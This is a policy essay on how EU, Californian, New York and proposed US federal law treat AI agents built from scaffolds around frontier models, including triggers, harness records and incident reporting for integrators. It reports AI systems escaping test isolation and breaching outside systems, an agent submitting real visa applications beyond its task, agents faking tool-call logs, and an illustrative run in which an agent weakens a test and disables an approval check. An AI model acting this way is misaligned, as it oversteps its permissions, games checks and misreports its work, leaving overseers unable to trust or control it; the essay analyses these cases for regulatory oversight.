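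Suppose a start-up buys API access to another developer's model, which was trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The start-up writes a scaffold that gives the model a debugger, a code browser and a team of subagents, and sells the result as an agent that finds and exploits security flaws in its customers' own software. The model is much better at hacking in this scaffold than it was in any of the developer's tests. The start-up itself has used no training compute.

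### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and is taking effect in stages. It has one set of duties for general-purpose AI models and another for AI systems.

A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its *provider*, usually the company that developed it, must keep technical documentation ready for regulators, inform the companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the model counts as posing "systemic risk" unless the provider persuades the Commission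 otherwise. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass this threshold. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents. The model in the example used 20 times the threshold amount of training compute, so its developer has all of these duties.

Most duties for systems depend on what the system is for. A few uses are illegal, and systems that talk to people or generate content have to make clear that they are AI. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or a safety component in a medical device. The provider of a high-risk system has to document it, assess whether it meets the Act's requirements, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents. These duties cover the system's scaffold and tools as well as its model.

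The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amending law, the "Digital Omnibus", moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date is now 2 August 2028. According to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that a system on the market before its deadline will be subject to the rules only if somebody substantially modifies it afterwards. Agent builders change their scaffolds constantly, so whether the rules cover agents already on the market may depend on how regulators interpret "substantially".

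The Act does not treat agents as a separate category. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is itself an AI system, so both sets of rules can apply. These duties may fall on different companies, because under the guidelines whoever supplies the model is responsible for the model, and whoever builds it into a system is responsible for the system. Anthropic has both roles for Claude Code, while the start-up is only the provider of a system.

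The start-up's duties therefore depend on whether its agent is high-risk, which it probably isn't. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include hacking tools. It does include safety components of critical digital infrastructure, but Recital 55 excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. The start-up still has some transparency duties. For example, if the agent writes to a programmer about a flaw, it must disclose that it is an AI and, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), on whose behalf it is acting. But the start-up does not have to tell any authority how good the agent is at hacking.

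A less specialised agent might be treated more strictly. Mayer Brown reports that, under the Commission's draft guidance from May 2026, a provider who presents a system as broadly applicable, without excluding high-risk uses, intends it for those uses too. An agent sold for "any office task" could then be high-risk because an employer might use it to rank job applicants, while an agent sold only for hacking would not be. This makes sense because the high-risk rules are largely meant to protect people from bad automated decisions and unsafe products. But a scaffold can multiply an agent's dangerous capabilities without changing its intended purpose, and then the agent's classification stays the same.

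A customer could also change the classification. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that someone whose modification makes a system high-risk may become its new provider. If a water company adapted the start-up's agent to operate the safety shut-off on its pumps, the water company might take on the provider's duties. CERRE also notes that an agent's intended purpose can be hard to determine.

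The Digital Omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office, which already supervised general-purpose models, sole responsibility for most systems whose provider developed the underlying model or belongs to the same corporate group as the developer. National authorities supervise most other systems. In the example, the AI Office would therefore receive the developer's report on the model, but a national authority would supervise the start-up. Neither would automatically have the information to tell how much the scaffold had added.

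### Scaffolds in the Safety and Security Code

The EU's most detailed treatment of scaffolds is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary code that developers can follow to show they are meeting their duties for models with systemic risk. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted its chapter on safety and security.

Recital (b) of the chapter limits it to providers of these models "and not AI systems". But signatories also recognise that, as far as they can reasonably foresee, their risk assessments should include the system architecture, the other software that people may combine with the model, and the computing power available at inference time. The duty stays with the model's developer, who must consider systems that other companies might build. In the example, the developer could easily foresee that somebody would connect the model to a debugger and run several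 copies at once, but might not foresee the particular arrangement that made the start-up's agent so effective.

Appendix 3.2 turns this into a standard for testing. Signatories have to match the elicitation that relevant malicious actors could manage. They also have to test with scaffolding and tools equivalent to those in the context where they expect people to use the model. That context includes integrations the developer is planning or considering, as well as integrations already in use with similar models, if the developer knows of them and cannot rule out a similar use of its own model. So if the start-up had first built its agent on a rival's model and published the design, the developer would have to test its new model in an equivalent scaffold. It would not have to do so if the start-up had kept the design secret, though it would still have to match what malicious actors could do.

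Signatories must also include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin must account for possible under-elicitation and for capability improvements after the assessment, so it is a version of the safety buffer that Davidson and colleagues recommended. The code does not specify the margin's size.

After a model's release, Measure 7.6 requires signatories to update its report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their justification for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined". Samwald and colleagues' examples of such grounds include a material change in the model's capabilities through additional tools or more inference compute, and a material change in how people use the model or integrate it into AI systems. Only some new integrations therefore require an update.

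A connection to a calendar would not normally count. The start-up's agent might, if the developer had justified the release partly by the model's failure on certain hacking tests that the agent could now pass. But if the developer had already assumed that the model was good at hacking and had restricted access to it, the agent might not undermine the justification. The answer depends on the argument the developer made at release, so two developers could reach different conclusions about the same scaffold.

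The deadline for an update depends partly on who made the change. If the developer deliberately changes the model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For other changes, it must update the report within a "reasonable" time of learning about them. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed or another exception applies.

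All of this depends on the developer finding out about the scaffold. The code suggests ways to do so, such as watching code repositories and public forums. Signatories must monitor their models inside any systems they sell themselves and, if the AI Office asks, describe what they know about how their models are integrated into AI systems. The start-up does not have to tell the developer anything, so the developer may have little information beyond the start-up's API requests.

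The Commission can also run tests itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand access to the weights, hosting infrastructure and system state of a model it is evaluating, potentially at the same level as the developer's own employees. Officials or outside experts could then put the model in a better scaffold and measure what the developer's tests had missed. The Commission gained the power to fine model providers only in August 2026. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, so it is too early to know how strictly the office will apply these standards.

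### When a modifier becomes the provider of a model

A downstream developer can also acquire duties for a model that it did not originally train. The AI Act allows for this but does not specify how large a change is necessary. In its guidelines, the European Commission takes the view that a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, it compares the training compute used for the modification with that of the original model:

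C_mod > C_orig / 3

For the model in the example, the threshold is about 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the modifier neither knows nor can estimate C_orig, the Commission substitutes a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model. This could matter because developers often keep their training compute secret. In the example, the substitute would lower the threshold by a factor of 20, to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

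Even the lower threshold is far more compute than ordinary fine-tuning uses. The guidelines give a common approximation for the training compute of a large language model, C ≈ 6 · P · D, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. If the model has a trillion parameters and the start-up fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of successful hacking runs, the fine-tuning uses about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The start-up would need about 5,500 times as much text to reach the lower threshold. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the test and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

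The Commission narrowed the test when it finished the guidelines in July 2025. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) compares them with an earlier draft, in which an original developer's own changes could also create a new model. In the final version, anything the original developer does after the main training run starts counts as part of the same model's life, and the compute test applies only to other companies. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union could interpret the Act differently.

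The start-up's scaffold uses no training compute, so it is far below the threshold. Because the test is only indicative, someone might argue that a scaffold that significantly changes a model's capabilities should count anyway. That argument looks weak because the guidelines distinguish between modifying a model and integrating it into a system, and a company that only integrates a model becomes the provider of the system.

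The code of practice includes more in what belongs to a model. In its glossary, versions "with access to different tools" can be versions of the same model. The developer may therefore have a new version to assess if it connects its model to a debugger, but under the guidelines the start-up does not modify the model by connecting it to the same debugger.

If the start-up fine-tunes the model through an API, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. The Commission thinks that control over the weights may help determine who has modified a model, so the developer might be responsible for the change even if the start-up supplied the data and paid for the training.

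### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a *frontier model* as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A *frontier developer* is a person or company that has trained or begun training such a model, and has used or intends to use that much computing power to train it. A *large frontier developer*, which has additional duties, is one whose combined revenue with its affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

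The developer in the example is a frontier developer, and the start-up is not. If the start-up obtained the weights and trained the model further, the EU and California could reach different answers:

| What the start-up does | Training compute it uses | Provider of the model in the EU? | Frontier developer in California? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds tools, subagents and more inference compute | 0 | No | No |
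| Fine-tunes on 100 million tokens | 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | No | No |
| Continues training on a large scale | 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes, on the indicative test | Probably not |
| Continues training on a still larger scale | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes, on the indicative test | Probably |

The EU and California differ in the third row because the EU test is relative to the size of the original model, while California's definition of a developer seems to require that the company itself used more than 10²⁶ operations.

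SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report. The law does not define "substantially modified", but each large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that explains how it decides when a modification is large enough to need a new report.

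This gives developers a lot of discretion over scaffolds. A company could make it a policy to add new tests to its report whenever it releases a major agent, as OpenAI did with dots. It could also decide that only changes to the weights count. The statute's wording somewhat favours this narrower reading, since it refers to a modified version of a model. Either way, the policy would cover only the developer's own changes.

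SB 53 comes closer to system-level reporting in its rules on internal use. Large developers must assess and manage catastrophic risks from using frontier models inside their own companies, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They send summaries of these assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. An agent inside an AI company may have access to unreleased research and much more computing power than any customer would pay for. The company probably could not assess the risk without considering the agent's tools and permissions.

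Frontier developers also have to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Suppose the start-up's agent carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and causes more than $1 billion of damage. The model's developer has to report the incident if the model materially contributed to the damage. SB 53 exempts harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software only if the model did not materially contribute, so the exemption would seldom apply to an agent whose model chooses the targets and writes the attacks. The start-up has no duty to report, but it could do so voluntarily through the channel California provides for the public.

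By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It has to consider whether companies could tell in advance that a definition would cover them, how simple the definition would be to apply, and whether outsiders could verify which companies it covers. Training compute does well on all three, for the reasons that Heim and Koessler gave. A definition based on what people build around a model would do much worse, so the review seems more likely to change the compute threshold than to replace it with another measure. Any change would need new legislation, because the department can only make recommendations.

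New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state legislature passed an earlier version in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. Like SB 53, it places duties on companies that train frontier models and additional ones on those with large revenues. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The start-up's position is the same as in California because it has not trained a frontier model.

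### Proposals in Congress

The United States has no comparable federal law. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (July 2026) announced a bill that would set national rules for developing and deploying frontier AI. The bill came out of a much longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act.

FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares that draft with the laws in California and New York. Under the draft, a company needed more than $50 million in revenue to be a frontier developer, while the state laws use revenue only to decide which frontier developers count as large. A small company that trained a very large model could therefore have duties in California but not under the draft.

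FPF also found two differences that matter for agents. First, the state laws count a risk as catastrophic only if the harm would come from a single incident, and the draft had no such condition. If criminals used a cyber agent to steal modest sums from a million people, the combined losses might count under the draft but not under the state laws. Second, the draft's definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm, so a developer might have to report an attack that somebody stopped in time. Both changes would give regulators more information about what agents do in practice, but it would still come from the company that trained the model.

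According to FAI, a technology policy think tank, the version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, while generally leaving states free to regulate how people deploy and use AI. This is close to a division between models and systems, which would have been hard to apply to agents. If a state required the start-up to report its agent's hacking ability, the state could argue that it was regulating a deployed product, and the start-up could reply that the ability came mainly from the frontier model.

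"The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None is law, and none would override stronger state laws. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. As Transformer describes them, all three are mainly about models and their developers.

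The proposed MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. An evaluator might test the model in a good scaffold at that stage, but the start-up would build its agent after the approval, so the regulator would need a way to reopen the decision. The proposed SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If the start-up's agent attacked the wrong company, the model's developer might have to pay, which would give it a strong reason to find out what its customers were building. The developer would have less reason to worry about an agent that did exactly what a criminal told it to do, if the courts did not consider that unintended.

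### Inference compute and training thresholds

The start-up's agent runs on a model above every threshold discussed here. A different problem arises when somebody gets similar results from a model below them. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that this could undermine the whole approach of regulating AI by training compute. If inference compute becomes a major source of capability, a model below the threshold that runs for a long time could outperform a model above it that runs briefly.

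A simple formula shows how the trade-off might work. Suppose the score S on some task depends on training compute C and on the inference compute I used for each attempt:

S = a · log C + b · log I

Here a and b are positive constants. Dividing training compute C by k leaves the score unchanged if inference compute I is multiplied by k^(a/b). Suppose, for illustration, that a is twice b. The start-up could then switch to a model trained on a quarter of the compute, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and get the same result with 16 (4²) times as much inference compute. That model is below the SB 53 threshold, so even its developer would have no duties under that law, but it is still above the EU threshold.

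The actual exchange rate varies between tasks, and more inference probably stops helping at some point. But DeepSeek-V3.2's results against Gemini 3 showed that the effect occurs in practice.

Ord distinguishes between inference during deployment and inference during training, when a developer uses one model's output to train another. Current laws already count part of the second kind. For models with systemic risk, the European Commission includes the compute used to generate training data that is not publicly accessible. A developer that generates 100 examples and keeps the best ten has to count the compute for all 100, but not the compute that went into training the model that generated them. Suppose a company uses 10²⁴ FLOP to generate training data with the 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP model, then uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a smaller model on that data. The smaller model's total is 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP,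 below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, although the model may have learned a lot from one far above that threshold.

None of these laws counts inference during deployment toward the total. Counting it would be hard because a developer cannot know before release how much computing power its customers will use. A limit on each customer's use would raise different problems, since a hospital might have good reasons to use far more than a hacker does.

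The main reply to Ord is that a threshold only has to work as an initial filter. Once a model is over the threshold, a regulator can require tests with large inference budgets, as Appendix 3.2 of the EU code does. A company also pays only once to train a stronger model, and every user benefits, while someone who makes up for a weaker model with 16 times as much inference pays for it on every task. Ord himself expects high running costs to reduce the impact of the first human-level models.

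This is a good reply to worries about widespread use, but it is less convincing for an attack that only has to succeed once, because a government or a rich criminal group could easily afford to run one task at 16 times the price. A lower threshold would catch more of the models such attackers might use, but it would also burden the developers of many harmless models.

The European Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, and it notes that the model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. If scaffolded agents built on a smaller model turned out to be dangerous, the Commission could use this power to impose duties on the model's developer. SB 53 gives no California agency an equivalent power to designate individual models.

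## The case for duties on deployed systems, and their design

The start-up with the hacking agent has no duty in Europe, California or New York to tell anyone how good the agent is at hacking. The argument for imposing one is that some of the agent's ability appeared only when the start-up connected the model to its tools. The start-up knows what those tools are and who uses them, while the model's developer may know neither. A regulator that wants to find out about the ability should therefore ask the start-up. Each step of this argument is partly true, and the exceptions affect what kind of duty would make sense.

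### Who knows what

There is good evidence that building a model into a system can add capability. Epoch AI's 2025 essay *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (Somala, Ho and Krier) points out that OpenAI's o3 did much better with tools than without, and that Claude Code made Claude a far more capable programmer. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites a more dramatic comparison from SWE-Bench Mobile, a test of phone app development. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 2% of the tasks in the open-source scaffold OpenCode and 12% in the commercial product Cursor. But the test had only 50 tasks, so the difference was between one task solved and six, and the comparison did not equalise computing budgets.

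A scaffold can also change how an agent behaves. In July 2026, during internal hacking tests, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and other organisations' systems. The tests did not include the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. As Gertler and colleagues report, OpenAI later found in preliminary experiments that its production scaffold and instructions could make models over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. This is one developer's result on one test, but it suggests that a report on a model in one scaffold could be badly wrong about its behaviour in another.

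Much of this evidence comes from scaffolds that the model's developer built, such as Claude Code and Big Sleep. When one company makes both the model and the scaffold, it has all the information, and a regulator could simply extend the model report to cover the company's own agents. A system-level duty would still improve the timing of reports. The company would have to report when it launched or substantially changed an agent, as OpenAI did with dots, even if it had released the model earlier.

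The case for a separate duty on *integrators*, the developers who build scaffolds around other companies' models, depends on what outsiders can achieve. Outside teams scored about 20 points higher than some developers' own products on Terminal-Bench. Goemans and colleagues also cite several independent groups that have built systems for finding software vulnerabilities.

An integrator knows which tools it has supplied but may know less about its users. A company that sells subscriptions has a list of customers, but somebody who publishes a scaffold's code online may have no idea who runs it or what they add to it. The integrator may know least about the model. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) warn in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that downstream developers may lack the access or information to identify the risks they have created. A small start-up is also unlikely to employ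 anyone who could seriously test whether its agent helps people make biological weapons.

The model's developer knows more than the argument implies, at least when customers use its API, because descriptions of their tools normally pass through its servers. But it may not know what a customer has authorised or what happened after the model's last reply.

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, give a legal reason to look beyond the model's developer. The law usually limits liability to foreseeable harms, and the developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee many of its uses. They recommend that regulators focus on uses and consequences. They would accept rules based on technical properties only where rules about uses are impractical, where the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and where the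 benefits outweigh the costs.

This favours duties on deployed systems over duties on models, but it is also a reason not to regulate every scaffold, because having a debugger or a team of subagents is a technical property too. Wang and colleagues describe how a rule based on a technical property went wrong in agriculture. European law on genetically modified crops covered those made with recombinant DNA technology, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be just as risky. Similarly, if a law covered agents with more than ten subagents, builders could avoid it by having one agent do the same jobs in sequence.

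A duty aimed at severe harms, such as major cyberattacks, would meet the three conditions more easily. Criminal law already forbids those attacks, but prosecuting an attacker afterwards is a poor substitute for learning in advance that an agent makes them easy.

### From fine-tuned models to scaffolds

Williams and colleagues distinguish fine-tuning from other modifications, which can change either a model's internals (such as its weights) or its "externals", for example by adding a scaffold. Their proposals cover both, but many of the duties were clearly written with fine-tuning in mind. Here is how five of their six kinds of duty might apply to the start-up:

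| Duty | Example from Williams and colleagues | Would it work for scaffolds? |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Register before modifying a model above a compute threshold | Only with a narrower trigger, or everyone who connects a tool would have to register |
| Documentation | Update the original model's documentation | Yes, if the update describes tools and permissions |
| Testing | Produce a safety case for the modified model | Yes, and the integrator has the complete system to test |
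| Safeguards | Add safety training if the original safeguards have changed | Often not, because API customers may be unable to retrain the model, but they can restrict tools, require approvals and screen users |
| Reporting | Tell the original developer about safety incidents | Yes, with almost no change |

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Williams and colleagues suggest that a downstream developer might not need a new one if it can show that its changes stay within the limits of the original. Suppose the model developer's safety case depends on the model failing all ten hacking tests. The start-up runs the same tests in its own scaffold, and the agent passes four. The original argument no longer holds, so the start-up has to add protections or make a new argument. The start-up can run this check only if the model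 developer shares the tests.

Williams and colleagues would limit these duties to a small group of downstream developers. The original model must already be regulated, and the developer must either have knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or have another reason to think the modification could create unacceptable risk. That reason could be a warning from the original developer, much better performance on tasks from a high-risk domain, or the use of a lot of compute. These developers would register, then show either that the risk was still acceptable or that new safeguards dealt with it.

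The compute criterion would not work for scaffolds, because they use no training compute. Williams and colleagues suggest that it could start at 10% of the threshold for regulating the original model. For the EU's systemic-risk rules, that would be 10²⁴ FLOP. The start-up would instead qualify because its agent became better at hacking. A scaffold that broke a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces might count as a change to the safeguards, even though the model stayed the same.

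Anyone who builds on an unregulated model would be exempt. Williams and colleagues chose this limit because they want the duties to support the rules on model developers without covering models those rules leave out. The limit keeps the scheme small, but it misses people who make up for a weaker model with a good scaffold and a large inference budget.

They also compare the problem with aviation. A company that wants to fit new wing tips to an existing aircraft to save fuel needs a supplemental type certificate, which requires showing that the whole aircraft is safe with the new part. Regulators treat minor changes more lightly. A system-level duty could work similarly, by requiring a test of the model and scaffold together after a major change, although builders change scaffolds much more often than airlines change wings.

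Williams and colleagues do not think governments should impose such duties yet. They recommend voluntary guidance, rules that make model developers plan for modifications, and close monitoring of actual harm. In 2025 they found verified cases of harm by downstream developers "surprisingly scarce". The espionage campaign that autumn was a clear case, but it does little to support registration, because state-sponsored hackers would not have registered. Duties on integrators mostly affect honest builders. Regulators could learn from these duties what a good scaffold makes possible, and criminals could find it harder to misuse commercial products, but a criminal group's private scaffold would stay hidden.

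### What should trigger a duty

Williams and colleagues say a good trigger should track risk, be easy to measure, be hard to game and not cover too many people. No single trigger for scaffolds does well on all four requirements.

The most direct option is *measured uplift*, the difference between a system's score on some dangerous task and the score the model's developer reported:

U = φ(s) − φ₀

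Here φ(s) is the system's score and φ₀ is the developer's. Goemans and colleagues think system providers become important to safety when integration gives "significant uplift", but they do not say how much uplift is significant.

Uplift depends on how well the developer tested the model. Suppose a score of 60 is dangerous and an integrator's system scores 62. If a careful developer had reported 55, the uplift would be 7 points. If a careless one had reported 30 for the same model, it would be 32. The integrator's duties should not depend on that. A better rule would apply when a system crosses a danger level τ that the model had not reached in the developer's tests:

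φ₀ < τ ≤ φ(s)

Under this rule, the system would trigger the duty in both cases. If the developer had reported 65, the system would not trigger it, because the developer should already have taken precautions for a model at that level. A regulator could set further levels for more serious dangers, as OpenAI does with High and Critical.

Measurement remains a problem. An agent that succeeds at 55% of such tasks in the long run would score at least 60% on a 50-task test more than a quarter of the time. An integrator also can't know whether it has a duty until it runs the test, which gives it a reason not to run it. General benchmarks are easier to run, but a better score on ordinary programming does not prove that an agent is better at hacking. The rule could also cover integrators who had good reason to expect a dangerous improvement, whether or not they tested for it.

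A *high-risk domain* is easier to identify. Goemans and colleagues single out systems built for coding, machine-learning research and cybersecurity. This criterion would cover the start-up's agent without any test. But it would also cover a harmless tool that sorts security alerts, and miss a general office agent that is good at hacking.

*Permissions and autonomy* are other possible criteria. Matias and Zhang argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026) that autonomy, deployment context and tool use would be better criteria than training compute. A regulator could learn a lot from a product's settings, such as whether the agent can send emails or run programs without asking. But a system can be dangerous even if it can't act. For example, an assistant that only searches scientific papers could still teach a novice to handle a dangerous virus.

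Settings can also change after release. Claude Code has modes that range from asking the user for approval to bypassing permission checks. If a rule covered only agents that act without approval, a vendor could avoid the rule by requiring approval by default and letting customers turn that requirement off.

The *number of users* is fairly easy for an online service to count and indicates how many people an accident could affect. Matias and Zhang note that Meta's agent system Muse gained more than four million users soon after its release in September 2026. But it is a poor guide to the risk of deliberate attacks, which may need only one user. Popularity also does not guarantee good documentation. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, studied the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Downloads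 explained less than 1% of the variation in how much the documentation covered safety and governance, though the study measured coverage crudely, by counting keywords.

Four invented systems show how the triggers differ:

| System | Crosses a danger level that the developer's tests did not | High-risk domain | Acts widely without approval | Over a million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up's hacking agent, 200 customers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
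| Assistant that coaches novices in biology, 5,000 users | Possibly | Yes | No | No |
| Office agent with its own browser, 4 million users | Unknown without a test | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shop chatbot that only answers questions, 10 million users | No | No | No | Yes |

Combining them would probably be best. Domain and permissions could serve as an easy-to-apply initial filter, much as training compute does for models. Any system that met either criterion would need a basic record, incident reporting and a short test. Only those that crossed a danger level would also need registration, fuller testing and extra safeguards. In the table, the filter would select the first three systems and exclude the chatbot.

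Even this filter might select many harmless products. According to Matias and Zhang, people had downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and half of the downloaded agents were designed to work in unconstrained environments. The basic record would therefore have to be easy to produce.

### The harness record

Gertler and colleagues propose a standard record of which model ran in which harness (their word for the whole scaffold). They divide the harness into eight components. To be included, a component had to recur across systems, have its own mechanism or way of failing, and plausibly affect capability, safety, auditability or cost. The harness can be divided in other ways. Guo and colleagues divided it into six jobs, and *Harness Engineering* identified seven subsystems in the coding agents it studied.

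The most useful distinction for safety is between sandboxing and permissions. A sandbox is a technical barrier that limits which files, networks and programs the agent can reach. Permissions determine what it may do inside that barrier without approval. If an agent deletes important files in its own workspace, the permissions have failed, even though the sandbox is intact. Stricter approval rules, however, may not stop an agent that breaks out of the sandbox. Readers can't tell which problem is more likely from a report that mentions only a "security layer".

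Here is a shortened record for Mender, an invented agent that repairs faults in a company's software. The eight components are in the rows from orchestration to runtime:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Release and models | Mender 2.1; Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the main agent, Claude Haiku 4.5 for subagents |
| Orchestration and planning | Writes a plan, uses up to four subagents, stops when all tests pass or after 200 steps |
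| Context and memory | Opens files as needed, keeps notes between sessions, summarises long histories |
| Tool and action interfaces | File editor, command line and test runner; no web search |
| Operational knowledge | Vendor's instructions, followed by the customer's coding rules |
| Sandboxing | One project folder; network access only to the customer's package server |
| Permission model | Edits freely, asks before installing packages or deleting files, may not publish code |
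| Verification, evaluation and observability | Runs the customer's tests after every edit and logs every command |
| Execution runtime and lifecycle management | Saves its progress after each successful test; retries failed commands twice; two-hour limit |
| What can change | Customer may change coding rules and permissions; agent may change only its notes |

This describes the product at release, but perhaps not the agent that actually ran, because customers change settings and some agents can edit their own tools. Gertler and colleagues therefore also want a copy of the configuration at the start of each run, a list of material changes during it, and the configuration and outcome at the end. A change is material if it affects one of the eight components, the model, or the ability to keep and undo changes. Ordinary tool calls do not need an entry. Each entry should include the old and new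 settings, who requested and who authorised the change, how long it lasted and whether anyone reversed it.

A simplified record of one Mender run might look like this:

- **10:00, start:** release settings, except that the customer has allowed package installation without approval.
- **10:42, verification:** the agent changed a test so that it accepts incomplete output. Nobody authorised this.
- **11:05, tools:** the agent gave a new script permission to write to the project. The customer approved.
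- **11:07, permissions:** the agent turned off the approval requirement for that script. Nobody authorised this.
- **11:30, end:** all tests passed. The three changes were still in effect.

The sequence follows an example that Gertler and colleagues use to show how small changes can add up to a serious loss of control. Anyone with only the release record and the test results would think the run had gone well.

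An agent that can turn off an approval requirement may also be able to leave that change out of the log. Gertler and colleagues recommend storing the log where the agent cannot alter it and comparing it with independent observations. Even with these protections, an entry can be false when it is first written. After OpenAI's July incident, METR investigators found that agents had faked some tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, so the recorded commands differed from the ones that ran. The faked parts were small, and the investigators did not establish that any agent had successfully changed earlier entries.

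Current products would need changes to produce these records. Gertler and colleagues conclude from Claude Code's public documentation that it does not automatically produce any of the three run-level records, although its logs allow a partial reconstruction. They want the software to generate the records from its own configuration, because separate documents soon go out of date. Their evidence comes mostly from coding agents, so the components might need changes for other kinds of work.

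The record would let somebody repeat a test under the same conditions, and it would help the model's developer decide which scaffolds to try in its own tests. The developer could no longer say that it had no way to know about a successful design. The record does not show how dangerous a system is, however. For example, nobody could tell from Mender's table whether Mender could find a serious flaw in a web browser.

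No law requires such a record, but Gertler and colleagues expect benchmark leaderboards and large buyers to ask for it first. Companies may worry about revealing trade secrets. The paper says the public version could leave out source code and private prompts, as long as authorised auditors could check the originals. It cites the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components, as a precedent for useful partial disclosure.

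### Incident reports from integrators

Incident reporting avoids some of the difficulty with triggers, because the incident shows which system needs attention. The main duties currently fall on frontier developers. LawAI, a legal think tank, reports that Illinois now has an incident-reporting law similar to those in California and New York. New York's registration is equally narrow. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) describes it as open to large frontier developers.

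Even developers' duties are uncertain. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face and other organisations, and LawAI thinks it is far from clear whether the Hugging Face breach triggered any of the state reporting laws.

The federal government is also focusing on developers. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice form failed to load, the model found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. After Anthropic disclosed this in October, a White House task force said AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models.

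In these cases, the developer was running the model, so it was the right company to ask. If somebody else had been running a downloaded copy, the developer might have known nothing. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Matias and Zhang therefore want incident reporting to cover everyone in the deployment supply chain.

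The claim that compute thresholds cannot account for agents is too strong, because nearly all the agents in Staufer and colleagues' catalogue rely on three companies that train models above the thresholds. But the thresholds miss many open-weight models, and they do not show regulators what an agent did in a particular run.

Suppose the start-up's agent attacks the wrong company's server and causes $50,000 of damage, far too little to count as a catastrophe under SB 53. If integrators had to report, the start-up could send its run record to both the regulator and the model's developer, and the developer could check whether other customers' agents were doing the same thing. Williams and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in EU food law. Each business has to know who supplied its ingredients and which businesses bought its products, so regulators can trace contamination in both directions.

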